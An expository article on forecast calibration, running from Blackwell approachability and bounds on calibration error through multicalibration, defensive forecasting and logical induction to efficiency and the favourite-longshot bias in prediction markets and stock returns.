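The minimax theorem shows that a suitable method exists but does not construct one. Mannor and Stoltz obtain one from a theorem that David Blackwell proved in 1956 about repeated games in which the payoff is a list of numbers. Here, each number records the gap between forecasts and outcomes at one probability on the grid. Blackwell's theorem applies to any target region that is convex, meaning that it contains every average of its points. A player can bring her average payoff into the region if, for each strategy her opponent might use, she has a reply whose payoff is in the region. For the forecaster, that reply is the grid value nearest to the true chance of rain.

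For yes-or-no questions, choosing at random between two neighbouring probabilities is enough for calibration. Suppose a forecaster uses multiples of 10%. If one of these has so far been neither too high nor too low, she uses it. Otherwise, because 0% can never be too high and 100% can never be too low, there must be two neighbours where the lower has been too low and the higher too high. She chooses at random between those two.

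Suppose these are 40% and 50%. When she said 40%, there were 6 more wet days than she forecast, and when she said 50%, there were 3 fewer. She now says 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3, in inverse proportion to these gaps. The sum of the squared gaps, which measures how bad her record is, is currently 45. It rises by 0.69 on average if it rains and by 0.62 if it stays dry, so the rainmaker's choice makes little difference. If she had simply said 40%, he could have added 7.56 by making it rain, and if she had simply said 50%, he could have added 3.25 by keeping it dry.

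She can't just announce the lottery's average, about 47%, instead of drawing a forecast from it. Mannor and Stoltz note that this would make the method deterministic again, and for any deterministic rule there is some sequence of weather that leaves its forecasts miscalibrated.

Their method for any number of possible outcomes requires the forecaster to solve an optimisation problem before each forecast. Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan (2010) show in *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* that any algorithm for Blackwell's problem can be converted into one that keeps regret low, and vice versa. Regret is how much worse a series of decisions does than the best single decision in hindsight. Their calibration algorithm runs in time proportional to log(1/ε) for an error of ε, whereas earlier methods took time proportional to a power of 1/ε.

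### How fast the error can shrink

Researchers usually state the speed of convergence in terms of the total error, which is the calibration error multiplied by the number of days, T. Hart's calibration error of 1/N after N³ days corresponds to a total error of T^(2/3), the rate Foster and Vohra had established. Even a forecaster who knows that a coin is fair has a total error of about √T when predicting its tosses. For two decades, nobody could narrow the gap between √T and T^(2/3).

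Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant used a board game to raise the lower bound to T^0.528 in 2021. *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Golowich and colleagues, 2024) improved both bounds using a variant of the game. The variant starts with a row of n empty cells. In each round, one player points to an empty cell and the other writes a plus or a minus in it. Before writing, the second player may erase any minuses to the left of the cell and any pluses to the right. The first player tries to maximize the number of signs that survive, and the second tries to minimize it.

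Each cell stands for a range of probabilities, and a sign stands for an error that the forecaster has built up in that range. A plus means that it has rained more often than she forecast there. She can reduce a plus at 60% by forecasting 60% on a day when the true chance of rain is only 50%. This is why a move in one cell lets her erase pluses to its right. Dagan and colleagues found a strategy that leaves at most about n^(1−ε) signs after n rounds, for some ε above zero, and proved that a forecaster can then hold her total error to about T^(2/3 − ε/18).

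Their proof doesn't give a value for ε, and because it relies on the minimax theorem, it doesn't give a practical method. In July 2026, Zhang supplied a method in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*. It runs the procedure of Dagan and colleagues with an estimate of each day's chance of rain in place of the true chance, and uses Blackwell's approach to control the resulting error. Its running time grows as T^(7/2)·log T, which is efficient in theory, but a million forecasts would take more than 10²¹ steps, ignoring constants. In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson gave the first specific exponent below two thirds, 0.66294, in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*.

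Dagan and colleagues still have the best lower bound on total calibration error over T days, T^0.54389. Their rainmaker ignores the forecasts, so the difficulty doesn't come from weather that reacts to the forecaster. The bound holds for any forecaster, including one who knows exactly how the weather is generated. Using many different probabilities leaves her too few days at each one for the frequencies to settle, while using fewer adds rounding error.

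The last column of this table shows how many questions each exponent would require to bring the average error down to 1 point if all the constants were 1. The constants are not all 1, so the figures only show how the exponents compare.

| Result | Growth of total error | Questions for an error of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Hart, achievable | T^0.66667 | 1,000,000 |
| Dai and Fishelson, achievable | T^0.66294 | 860,000 |
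| Dagan and colleagues, unavoidable | T^0.54389 | 24,000 |
| Fair coin tosses, unavoidable | T^0.5 | 10,000 |

### What a calibration test can show about an expert

The forecaster in Hart's proof can be calibrated without knowing any meteorology, using only a record of her own forecasts and the weather, and a way to draw random numbers. She will therefore pass a calibration test, as will someone who knows exactly how the weather works.

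An expert who knows the true probabilities can also pass a calibration test without revealing all she knows. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) describes a climate in which each day has an 80% chance of having the same weather as the day before. Over ten sample days, an expert who truthfully forecasts an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry day passes the paper's test. An expert who blurs her forecasts to 60% and 40% also passes, but one who exaggerates them to 100% and 0% fails. Yet in the long run the exaggerating expert has a better Brier score than the one who blurs, 0.20 compared with 0.24.

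A forecaster might make her forecasts less informative for money. Jain and Perchet's example is a financial analyst who earns a commission when a client buys a particular asset. They prove that, in the long run, she can stay calibrated while giving the same forecast on days with different true chances, as long as the forecast equals the average chance on those days. In the rain example, the expert could forecast 60% on two thirds of the days with a true chance of 80% and on one third of the days with a true chance of 20%. Knowing more gives her more ways to group days and so helps her steer the client, but she doesn't need that knowledge to be credible.

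Forecasts that pass the test are still useful to the person who relies on them. Jain and Perchet show that if he takes the best action for each calibrated forecast, he has no regret in the long run. For example, someone who uses the forecasts to decide whether to carry an umbrella does at least as well as he would by always or never carrying it, even if the forecaster is ignorant. But he isn't guaranteed to do any better.

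The employer could make the test harder, for instance by checking separately the days that follow rain. In this climate, an applicant who forecasts (r + 1)/(n + 2) soon says about 50% every day and is calibrated overall, but she fails the harder test because 80% of the days after rain are wet. V'yugin describes how Ehud Lehrer, and later Alvaro Sandroni and colleagues, extended Foster and Vohra's result to tests that select days by past weather as well as by forecast. For any list of such tests that the employer fixes in advance, however, an applicant can pass them all by using a randomised method, without any knowledge of the weather.

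V'yugin also constructs a random source of weather for which, with probability close to one, every forecasting algorithm in a broad class has the same weakness. For each algorithm, some computable rule selects days on which its calibration errors do not shrink to zero. So although a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can prepare for any given list of tests, no algorithm in this class can prepare for every computable test.

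In *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (1985), Dawid proposed a much stricter criterion than ordinary calibration, under which any two forecasters who both pass must agree in the long run. Under ordinary calibration, the expert who reports the true probabilities and the one who blurs them can both pass and still disagree forever.

### Calibration without randomness

Suppose it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. This rule defeats deterministic forecasters partly because ordinary calibration treats 49.9% and 50.1% as unrelated forecasts. If a forecaster alternates between the two, it rains every time she says 49.9% and never when she says 50.1%. Her calibration error is 0.501, even though she said roughly 50% every day and it rained on half of the days.

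Smooth calibration takes this into account by judging nearby forecasts together. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, define the smooth calibration error over T days as the largest value of

Σ f(pₜ)·(yₜ − pₜ)

where f gives each forecast a weight between −1 and 1, and the weights of two forecasts may not differ by more than the forecasts themselves. The weights for 49.9% and 50.1% can differ by at most 0.002, so the errors on wet and dry days almost cancel. The result is about 0.0005 per day.

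A deterministic forecaster can keep this kind of error small on every sequence. Ji and Gu cite an algorithm, published in 2025 by Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, that limits a related measure, the total amount by which one would have to change the forecasts to make them perfectly calibrated. After T questions, this total is never more than 2√T + 1. That limit averages 6.4 percentage points per forecast over 1,000 questions, 2 over 10,000 and 0.2 over a million.

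Ji and Gu prove that no method can improve on the √T rate, even with randomisation. Fair coin tosses are not enough to show this, because a forecaster can cancel past errors by shifting later forecasts slightly, which adds very little error. Their rainmaker makes these corrections add much more. Whenever there has been more rain than she forecast, he raises the chance of rain above 50%. To close the gap, she then has to forecast a chance even higher than his, so it rains less often than her high forecasts predicted. After too little rain, the same thing happens in reverse with her low forecasts. If she doesn't close the gap, it drifts until it reaches about √T/3, and from then on he repeats whichever weather keeps it there.

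Smooth calibration is useful to people whose decisions change gradually with the forecast, but much less useful to someone with a sharp threshold. Suppose a person takes an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is at least 50%. If they follow the forecaster who alternates between 49.9% on wet days and 50.1% on dry days, they will carry it on every dry day and leave it at home on every wet one.

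## Can others still predict the errors of a calibrated forecaster?

Other people can sometimes predict the errors of a calibrated forecaster. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every day, and it rains on half of all days. Her forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But suppose the wind blows from the west on half of the mornings, and it rains on 70% of those days and 30% of the others. Anyone who knows this pattern can tell from the morning wind whether her forecast is too low or too high.

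She meets the calibration condition, E[y − p | p] = 0, because her errors cancel out. But she fails the efficiency condition, E[y − p | I] = 0, if the observer's information I includes the wind, because her expected error is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 on west-wind days and −0.2 on other days.

### Turning predictable errors into bets

Suppose the forecaster has to trade contracts that pay one dollar if it rains, at a price equal to her forecast. On west-wind days a contract costs 50 cents and pays 70 cents on average, so a buyer earns 20 cents on average. On the other days a seller earns the same.

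In general, let s(I) be the number of contracts that a bettor buys when he knows I, with negative numbers for sales. His profit is s(I)·(y − p), and its expected value is

E[s(I)·(y − p)] = E[s(I)·E[y − p | I]]

If the inner expectation is always zero, every strategy based on I has an expected profit of zero. If it isn't, he can make money by buying when it is positive and selling when it is negative. Efficiency is therefore the same as a no-arbitrage condition: no betting strategy in a stated class makes an expected profit against the forecasts. Weaker conditions correspond to smaller classes of strategies:

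| What the bettor may use | What it means if he can't expect a profit |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so he trades the same amount every day | The forecasts are right on average |
| The forecast | They are calibrated |
| The forecast and one subgroup from a stated list | They are multicalibrated |
| Everything the observer knows | They are efficient relative to that observer |

A bettor who may trade only one contract a day can expect to earn at most the average size of the errors he can predict. For someone who sees only the forecast, this maximum equals the calibration error. In the west-wind example it is zero, while the person with the weathervane earns 20 cents a day. The forecaster could end his profits by saying 70% on west-wind days and 30% on the others, which would also lower her Brier score from 0.25 to 0.21.

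He profits only on average and still loses 50 cents on three west-wind days in ten. A Dutch book, by contrast, is a set of bets on which the forecaster loses whatever happens, because her prices are inconsistent. If she priced rain at 60 cents and no rain at 50 cents, someone could sell her both contracts for $1.10 and pay back exactly $1. In finance, "arbitrage" usually means a riskless profit like this one, but the condition above also rules out profits that are expected but not guaranteed. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used Dutch books to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability.

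Coherent prices don't protect a forecaster from people who know the weather better. The west-wind forecaster's prices are coherent, since she charges 50 cents for rain and 50 cents for no rain. Dawid's desert forecaster, who always says 90% where it rains on 10% of days, also has coherent prices, yet anyone who sells her rain contracts earns 80 cents per contract on average.

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, use a bettor's wealth to measure the evidence against a forecaster. The bettor starts with one dollar and may never go into debt. If the forecasts are the true probabilities, his chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1%. They also cite a converse by Ville. For any statistical test that rejects correct forecasts less than 1% of the time, some betting strategy turns one dollar into more than $100 whenever the test rejects the forecasts. So bets can detect anything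 that a statistical test can. In the west-wind example, a bettor who stakes 40% of his money every day, on or against rain depending on the wind, will typically reach $100 in about 56 days.

### Finding and correcting biased subgroups

The forecaster could look for these errors herself. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a procedure in which an auditor searches a list of subgroups for one where the average forecast is off by more than α. The forecaster shifts all her forecasts in that subgroup by the average error, keeping them between 0% and 100%. They repeat this until the auditor finds no such subgroup.

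Correcting the forecasts for one subgroup can bias those for another. Suppose a west wind predicts rain only because it tends to come with a falling barometer. Each occurs on half of all days, and the barometer falls on five in six west-wind days. The chance of rain is 80% when it falls and 20% when it doesn't. The forecaster starts at 50% every day, and the auditor first has her raise her forecasts for west-wind days to 70%. Her forecasts for falling-barometer days now average 67%, which is 13 points too low, so she raises those as well. Her forecasts for west-wind days are then 11 points too high on average, so the auditor has to correct them again.

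The procedure still ends, because every shift brings the forecasts closer to the true probabilities. Let p\* be the true probability of a case and p its forecast, and suppose the forecasts in a subgroup are too low by δ on average. Adding δ to them reduces the average squared distance from the truth within the subgroup by

average of [(p\* − p)² − (p\* − p − δ)²] = 2δ·δ − δ² = δ²

The same holds for forecasts that are too high, and limiting forecasts to between 0% and 100% never increases the distance. If the subgroup makes up at least a share γ of all cases, each shift of at least α reduces the average squared distance by at least γα². This average starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/(γα²) shifts. When α and γ are both 0.1, the limit is 1,000 shifts, or 250 if every forecast starts at 50%, because the average then starts at no more than 1/4. In the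 barometer example, the average starts at 0.09, and the three shifts reduce it to 0.070, 0.061 and 0.055.

The bound doesn't depend on how many subgroups are on the list. To forecast a new case, the forecaster takes her original forecast and applies the recorded shifts in order, so she doesn't need the whole list.

So far the procedure has only made the average forecast right in each subgroup. For multicalibration, the auditor must also check each subgroup at each level of forecast, such as the west-wind days on which she says 60% to 70%. Shifting the forecasts in such a small slice reduces the squared distance by much less. With ten levels, he can ignore any slice with less than 1% of its subgroup's cases, because all such slices together contain at most 10% of the subgroup. If a subgroup has a tenth of all cases, the smallest slice he checks has a thousandth of them, and the bound on the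 number of shifts rises from 1,000 to about 100,000, ignoring constants.

### What the search costs

The auditor has to estimate these averages from resolved cases. Because the slices depend on earlier shifts, he uses the same data to choose slices and to check them, and may end up correcting chance variation. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduce this risk by limiting what he learns from the data. He submits the current average forecast for a slice and gets an estimate of the actual average only if the forecast is clearly wrong. Otherwise he learns only that the forecast is close enough.

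*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) establishes how many cases any method needs to keep the calibration error in the worst subgroup, weighted by the subgroup's share of all cases, down to ε. If the list of subgroups can grow as ε shrinks, about 1/ε³ cases are necessary and sufficient, apart from logarithmic factors. Plain calibration needs about 1/ε². Ignoring constants, an error of 1 percentage point takes a million cases, compared with 10,000 for plain calibration. By the same measure, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm needed about 1/ε⁷. Later methods reduced this to 1/ε⁴ in 2022 and 1/ε³ in 2025.

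The proof that nobody can do better uses about 1/ε kinds of day, with the chance of rain rising in small steps from one kind to the next. A forecaster that is multicalibrated on a certain short list of subgroups must get nearly all of these chances right. Estimating one chance to within ε takes about 1/ε² days of that kind, so estimating them all takes about 1/ε³ days.

If the list of subgroups stays fixed while ε shrinks, 1/ε² cases are enough again. A list of k subgroups divides the cases into at most 2ᵏ combinations, and the forecaster can report the frequency in each. But 20 overlapping subgroups can form about a million combinations.

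The 1/ε³ requirement also applies to forecasts made one at a time against an arbitrary sequence of outcomes, where it corresponds to the old T^(2/3) rate for total error. Dagan and colleagues improved on that rate for plain calibration, but it cannot be improved for multicalibration with long lists of subgroups. Forecasting several quantities together requires even more cases. According to *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026), the exponent for d averages is d + 2, so a joint forecast of the chances of rain, frost and fog would need about 1/ε⁵ cases.

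A longer list of subgroups requires little extra data but can require much more computation. For example, specifying four out of 100 yes-or-no features can define about 63 million subgroups. The data requirement grows only with the natural logarithm of that number, which is about 18, but a simple search has to go through the whole list each time.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that finding a biased subgroup is, in general, essentially as hard as weak agnostic learning. Here that means finding any rule that predicts the forecaster's errors slightly better than chance, provided that some subgroup on the list predicts them well. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the worst-case running time of the search must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of subgroups. So a bias can survive even when the record contains plenty of evidence of it, because finding it would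 take too much computation.

### Setting a price the bettor won't trade at

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer's forecaster responds to a bettor before the outcome instead of correcting her errors afterwards. Each day the bettor tells her how many contracts he would buy or sell at every possible price, and she then chooses her forecast.

If the bettor would buy at some prices and sell at others, the forecaster picks a price in between at which he does neither. Such a price exists as long as his order changes continuously with the price. If he would buy at any price, she says 100%, and he pays a dollar for a contract that can't be worth more. If he would sell at any price, she says 0%. He can't profit on any day, whatever the weather, which is much stronger than having no expected profit.

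Suppose the person with the weathervane offers to buy 100·(0.7 − p) contracts on west-wind days and 100·(0.3 − p) on the others, where p is the price in dollars and a negative number means a sale. At 50 cents, he would buy 20 contracts on a west-wind day. The forecaster chooses the probabilities at which he would not trade, so she says 70% on west-wind days and 30% on the others. This makes her efficient relative to him without looking at the wind herself.

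The forecaster can handle many bettors by adding up their orders and choosing the price at which the total is zero. If 1,000 bettors start with a dollar each, their combined wealth never rises above $1,000. None of them may go into debt, so no single bettor can ever have more than $1,000.

She also doesn't need real bettors. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes forecasters who place imaginary orders based on their own past errors. In the simplest case, the order is the sum of all the errors so far. If it has rained more often than she forecast, she says 100%, and if it has rained less often, she says 0%. With a suitable rule for ties, this means forecasting that each day's weather will match the previous day's. After T days her average forecast is within 1/T of the frequency of rain, but the forecasts may be useless, because she has protected herself only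 against bettors who trade the same amount every day.

To protect herself against better-informed bettors, she also keeps a running total of her errors for each of several features, such as the wind, the barometer and the level of her own forecast. With d features that each take values between 0 and 1, Perdomo and Recht's method keeps each total, divided by T, below √(d/T) after T days. For 100 features, this limit is 10 percentage points after 10,000 days and 1 point after a million. Each forecast takes time roughly proportional to the number of features.

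Perdomo and Recht also show how the choice of features affects people who use the forecasts. Suppose a café earns $400 less on wet days, and its owner uses the forecasts to calculate expected earnings. If the forecasting method corrects the overall average error, the average of those estimates will be close to the café's actual average earnings. If rain costs the café more when the wind is from the west, the forecaster also needs to include wind as a feature.

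Vovk and colleagues tested a version that uses only past forecasts and outcomes. For each possible forecast, it adds up the earlier errors, giving most weight to those made at similar forecasts, and it chooses a forecast where the sum is zero. On 1,000 simulated tosses of a fair coin, its forecasts were almost the same as those of a rule that forecasts the frequency of ones so far. They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. The method's forecasts fell fairly quickly during the zeros, while the frequency rule would still have forecast about 25% at the end of them. During the ones, the method's forecasts rose again but stayed near 50% for a while.

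*Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) credits Levin with essentially introducing the continuous version of this idea, which others later rediscovered. *Predictions as statements and decisions* gives Takemura's more general form, which covers outcomes such as tomorrow's temperature as well as yes-or-no questions.

The method can fail if a bettor's order doesn't change continuously with the price. In the climate where it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%, Vovk and colleagues' forecasts approach 50%. A bettor who buys whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells otherwise will then earn about 50 cents a day. Because his order jumps from buying to selling at 50 cents, there may be no price at which he won't trade, and the forecaster again has to randomise.

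### Prices for mathematical claims

The same approach can work for claims that are already true or false but take time to check, such as whether a distant digit of π is a 7. A forecaster can't obey the laws of probability exactly here, because it would have to be as sure of every theorem as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) therefore requires only that no trader with limited computing power can exploit the forecaster's prices.

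Each day, a theorem-proving process releases more results, and the forecaster publishes a price for every claim. A share pays one dollar if the claim is true. Each trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices, and the time spent computing an order on day n must be at most polynomial in n. A trader exploits the prices if his possible losses stay limited while his possible gains grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues calculate these gains and losses by valuing his shares in every way consistent with the results released so far. They call a forecaster a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit its prices, and they give an algorithm for one.

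Traders can profit from contradictory prices even if nobody ever settles the claims. For example, suppose a trader buys ten shares in one claim at 20 cents each and ten in another at 30 cents each. If the process then proves that at least one of the claims is true, the shares, which cost $5, are worth at least $10, even if neither claim is ever proved on its own.

A forecaster whose 80% claims have too seldom turned out to be true can fix her calibration by saying 80% about claims she is sure of. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore also measure bias on any selection of claims that an efficient rule can pick out. With pᵢ for the price of claim i, yᵢ for its truth value and wᵢ for a weight between 0 and 1, the average bias is

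Σ wᵢ·(pᵢ − yᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

The rule for weighting a logical inductor's errors may use past and current prices, as long as the weights vary continuously with those prices and add up to infinity. The weighted average of its errors then comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, but it need not converge to zero.

The share of claims that are true may swing forever if the answers come in clusters. Suppose the claims come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the claims in each group are either all true or all false, depending on the group's own digit of π, which nobody can yet calculate. A price of 50 cents is reasonable for each claim. But each group, once complete, makes up about 90% of the claims so far, so the share that are true can jump from over 90% to under 10% and back.

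The theorem on unbiasedness from feedback gives a condition under which the average bias does converge to zero. The forecaster must be able to learn the answer to each selected claim before she has to assign a probability to the next one. More precisely, if the selected claims arrive on days f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on, the answer to the claim from day f(n) must be computable in time at most proportional to f(n+1).

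When answers arrive slowly, this condition excludes most of the record. A forecaster who makes one ten-year forecast every day makes about 3,650 before the first answer arrives, and all of them could share the same error. If the theorem applied to her forecasts, it would cover only a selection of about one forecast per decade.

The theorem also gives no useful indication of how long convergence takes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if you replace its prices on any finite number of days, so its first million days of prices could be nonsense. They call their algorithm theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical.

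### Observers outside the class

Each method stops a stated class of observers from predicting the forecaster's errors: those who use the listed subgroups, those whose orders she takes into account, or those with limited computing time. An observer outside the class may still predict them. For example, if no efficient rule can predict the distant digits of π, a logical inductor's price for "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. A trader with enough computing power to calculate the digits could buy only the winning shares and earn 90 cents on each.

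Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their method also works with other limits on the traders' computing time. A forecaster can widen the class by loosening the limit, but the algorithm then runs more slowly. A stricter limit makes the algorithm faster but lets it miss more patterns.

Correcting for one observer may barely reduce what another can earn. When the west-wind forecaster changes her forecasts to 70% on west-wind days and 30% on other days, the person with the weathervane can no longer expect a profit. But if the barometer is falling on a west-wind day, the chance of rain is 80%, so a rain contract at 70 cents is 10 cents too cheap. If it isn't falling, the chance is 20%, and the contract is 50 cents too expensive. The same profits are available in reverse on days without a west wind. Someone who watches both instruments can therefore still earn about 17 cents a day, almost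 as much as someone with only the weathervane could earn before she corrected her forecasts.

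## Do market prices and economic forecasts lose their predictable errors?

Traders can make money by finding predictable errors in prices, so a heavily traded market is the usual example of efficiency within one domain. Arbital compares its efficient agent to the share prices of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. These prices sometimes fall sharply, so they can be badly wrong, but the entry says that anyone who thinks they can reliably predict 10% changes a month ahead is mistaken.

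### How trading removes an error

Kalshi, a US exchange, lets people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) shows the offers on 7 May 2025 for a contract on whether US consumer prices had risen by more than 0.3% in April. A buyer could get $33.60 worth of contracts at 32 cents and another $3,336 worth at 33 cents. Suppose a trader knew that the chance was 40%. She would buy everything at 32 cents, then at 33, and continue until the cheapest remaining contract cost about 40 cents. After that, another trader with the same information could not profit from it.

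A few well-informed traders can make a whole market's prices more accurate. Research on Polymarket, another large prediction market, found that prices came closer to the eventual outcome when skilled traders did more of the trading, according to the Jerusalem Post. Of the accounts that looked skilled in one sample, 44% also looked skilled in a separate sample. So these traders improved the prices, but they could also keep finding errors in them.

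Trading costs stop traders from fully correcting prices. On the same day, a contract that inflation would be 0.3% or less cost 72 cents, and buying it was equivalent to selling the first contract at 28 cents. Kalshi also charged anyone who accepted an offer a fee of 7% of p(1 − p) dollars per contract, where p is the price in dollars, or about 1.5 cents here. A trader who accepted one of these offers could therefore expect a profit only if she put the chance of inflation above 0.3% at more than 33.5% or less than 26.6%. She could avoid the fee by posting her own offer, but perhaps nobody would accept it.

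### The efficient-market hypothesis

The efficient-market hypothesis says that prices already reflect the available information. In a 1970 review, Eugene Fama distinguished three forms of it by the information they cover. The weak form says that nobody can expect to beat the market by studying past prices. The semi-strong form extends this to all public information, such as company accounts and news, and the strong form adds private information. For a contract that pays $1, each form is the efficiency condition E[y − p | I] = 0 with a different information set I. An executive who profits from a secret merger plan refutes only the strong form, but someone who profits from price charts refutes all three, because every form covers past prices.

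These claims are hard to test on shares, because investors also expect a return for waiting and for taking risks. Suppose the shares of small companies return 3 percentage points a year more than those of large ones. The market may have underpriced them, or investors may demand the extra return because small companies are riskier. A test of efficiency therefore also tests a theory of what return investors require, and if the test fails, the market could be inefficient or the theory could be wrong. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem.

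Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that prices cannot be fully efficient if information is costly. If prices already reflected all information, nobody could recover the cost of research, so nobody would do any, and prices would have no way to reflect what research would find. Suppose satellite pictures cost $10 a day, and a trader who has them can buy 200 rain contracts before the price adjusts. To break even, she needs the price to be wrong by an average of 5 cents per contract. Some traders stop buying the pictures if the errors are smaller than that, which makes the errors grow, and more traders buy them if the errors are larger, which makes the errors shrink.

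Someone has to lose the money that informed traders earn. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, random variation in supply prevents others from working out what informed traders know from the price. On Kalshi, some of the money comes from people who bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly end in "no". *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) found this pattern in 41.6 million trades. These bets earn market makers, who stand ready to trade with anyone, enough to cover their losses to better-informed traders.

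### What happens after an error is published

If trading removes known errors, a predictable pattern in share returns should weaken once researchers publish it. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tested this on 97 variables that earlier studies had used to predict which shares would outperform. They compared the returns on portfolios based on each variable during the original study period, between that period and publication, and after publication.

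Returns were 26% lower outside the original period and 58% lower after publication. A portfolio that had earned 1% a month would earn 0.74% outside that period and 0.42% after publication. Some of the original patterns were partly luck, and McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% drop as the most that luck could explain. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who traded on the published research.

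That leaves 42% of the original return. Returns were higher for portfolios concentrated in shares that are hard to trade and have large price swings unrelated to the wider market, as one would expect if errors last longer where correcting them costs more. But some of the remaining return may be a reward for risk, and the joint-hypothesis problem makes this hard to rule out.

Patterns published more recently seem to fade more. *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, a paper from the investment firm CFM, measures how much return relative to risk falls after the original study period. It reports that this fall grows by 5 percentage points with each later year of publication. Investors may have become quicker to act on research, or researchers may have tested more patterns and published more flukes. The year of publication alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

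### Favourites and longshots

Betting prices are easier to test for predictable errors than share prices because each bet soon pays a fixed amount or nothing. The best-known error is the favourite-longshot bias, in which bets on unlikely outcomes return less on average than bets on likely ones. Researchers have documented it since the 1940s, although Bürgi and colleagues cite work that found no such bias in the Iowa Electronic Markets, an early prediction market.

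Bürgi and colleagues looked for the bias in 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025, each with at least $1,000 of trading. They recorded the last price before each market closed and, where possible, the prices at 24-hour intervals over the previous ten days. Buyers of contracts costing 10 cents or less lost more than 60% of their money after fees, while buyers of contracts above 70 cents earned a small profit.

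To test the prices formally, they used a regression that Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz introduced for economic forecasts in 1969:

y − p = α + ψ·p + ε

Here y is what the contract pays, p is its price, and ε is the part of the error that the price doesn't predict. If prices are unbiased, α and ψ are both zero. With prices in cents, Bürgi and colleagues estimated α at −1.736 and ψ at 0.034. On the estimated line, a 5-cent contract pays about 3.4 cents on average, a 50-cent contract about 50 cents, and a 95-cent contract about 96.5 cents. The line fits the cheapest contracts only roughly, since it gives a 1-cent contract a negative average payout.

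The test rejected the hypothesis that prices were unbiased at every interval from zero to ten days before closing, and also in the most heavily traded fifth of markets, where ψ was 0.032. The evidence that the market was learning is weak. The estimate of ψ fell from 0.048 in 2024 to 0.021 in early 2025, but it had been almost as low, at 0.023, in 2022.

The size and direction of the error also depend on the subject and the time left. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket to fit Platt curves. A slope above 1 means that prices were too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means that they were too extreme. These are some of the slopes for Kalshi:

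| Subject | Last hour | 12 to 24 hours left | 2 days to a week left | Over a month left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |

Ignoring any overall tilt towards "yes" or "no", a 70-cent contract corresponds to a chance of about 83% in political markets a few days before the outcome, and about 64% in weather markets in the last hour. Political markets on Polymarket also had prices too close to 50%. But Le estimates that when the slopes are also split by trade size, roughly half of the variation among them is estimation noise, so small differences in the table may mean little.

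Even the sign of the favorite–longshot bias can depend on how one averages returns. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, examined 561 million purchases on Polymarket. Contracts priced below 10 cents lost 19% per dollar spent, with a 95% confidence interval from a 47% loss to an 8% gain. They lost 6% when each contract counted equally, but gained 4% when each event counted equally, so that all the candidates in one election counted as one. Contracts priced at 90 cents or more gained between 0.3% and 0.8% on all three measures.

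When each contract counted equally, these longshots won slightly more often than their prices implied, yet their average return was negative. For example, suppose a 1-cent contract never pays and an 8-cent contract pays 10% of the time. The first price is 1 percentage point too high and the second is 2 points too low, so on average the prices are half a point too low. But the returns are −100% and +25%, an average loss of 37.5%. Cheap contracts have a large effect on average returns because a small error is a large share of their price.

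*Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026), which covers 23 million Kalshi trades on basketball, baseball and ice hockey, reports a much larger error at the end of matches. Between four hours and half an hour before the end, hockey prices matched the frequency of wins almost exactly. In the last ten minutes, hockey contracts priced at 10 to 40 cents almost never won, and the Platt slope was 4.56. Moshrefi suggests that traders holding the losing side overpay for the other side as insurance. That would make favourites too expensive, but in these data they were too cheap.

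Part of the effect may come from how the study selects trades. If a losing hockey team equalises just before the end, the match goes to overtime, and trades made shortly before the goal may no longer fall in the last ten minutes. Trades in the last ten minutes would then come mostly from matches without a late comeback. Traders couldn't have known for certain that they were in the last ten minutes, so they couldn't have profited from the whole pattern.

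### Why a small bias can survive

Suppose 5-cent contracts win 4% of the time. A buyer pays 5 cents for something worth 4, and so loses 20% on average. The seller puts up the other 95 cents of the possible payout. She earns 5 cents 96% of the time and loses 95 cents 4% of the time, an average profit of 1 cent on 95, or about 1%.

If she accepts someone else's offer, she pays Kalshi a fee of a third of a cent, which leaves her a return of about 0.7%. If she could earn 4% a year elsewhere, and the exchange pays no interest on her stake, she would do better elsewhere when the contract takes more than about 64 days to pay out. The trade is also risky, because her profit on each contract has a standard deviation of nearly 20 cents. She would need about 1,500 independent contracts before her expected profit was twice the standard deviation of her total profit.

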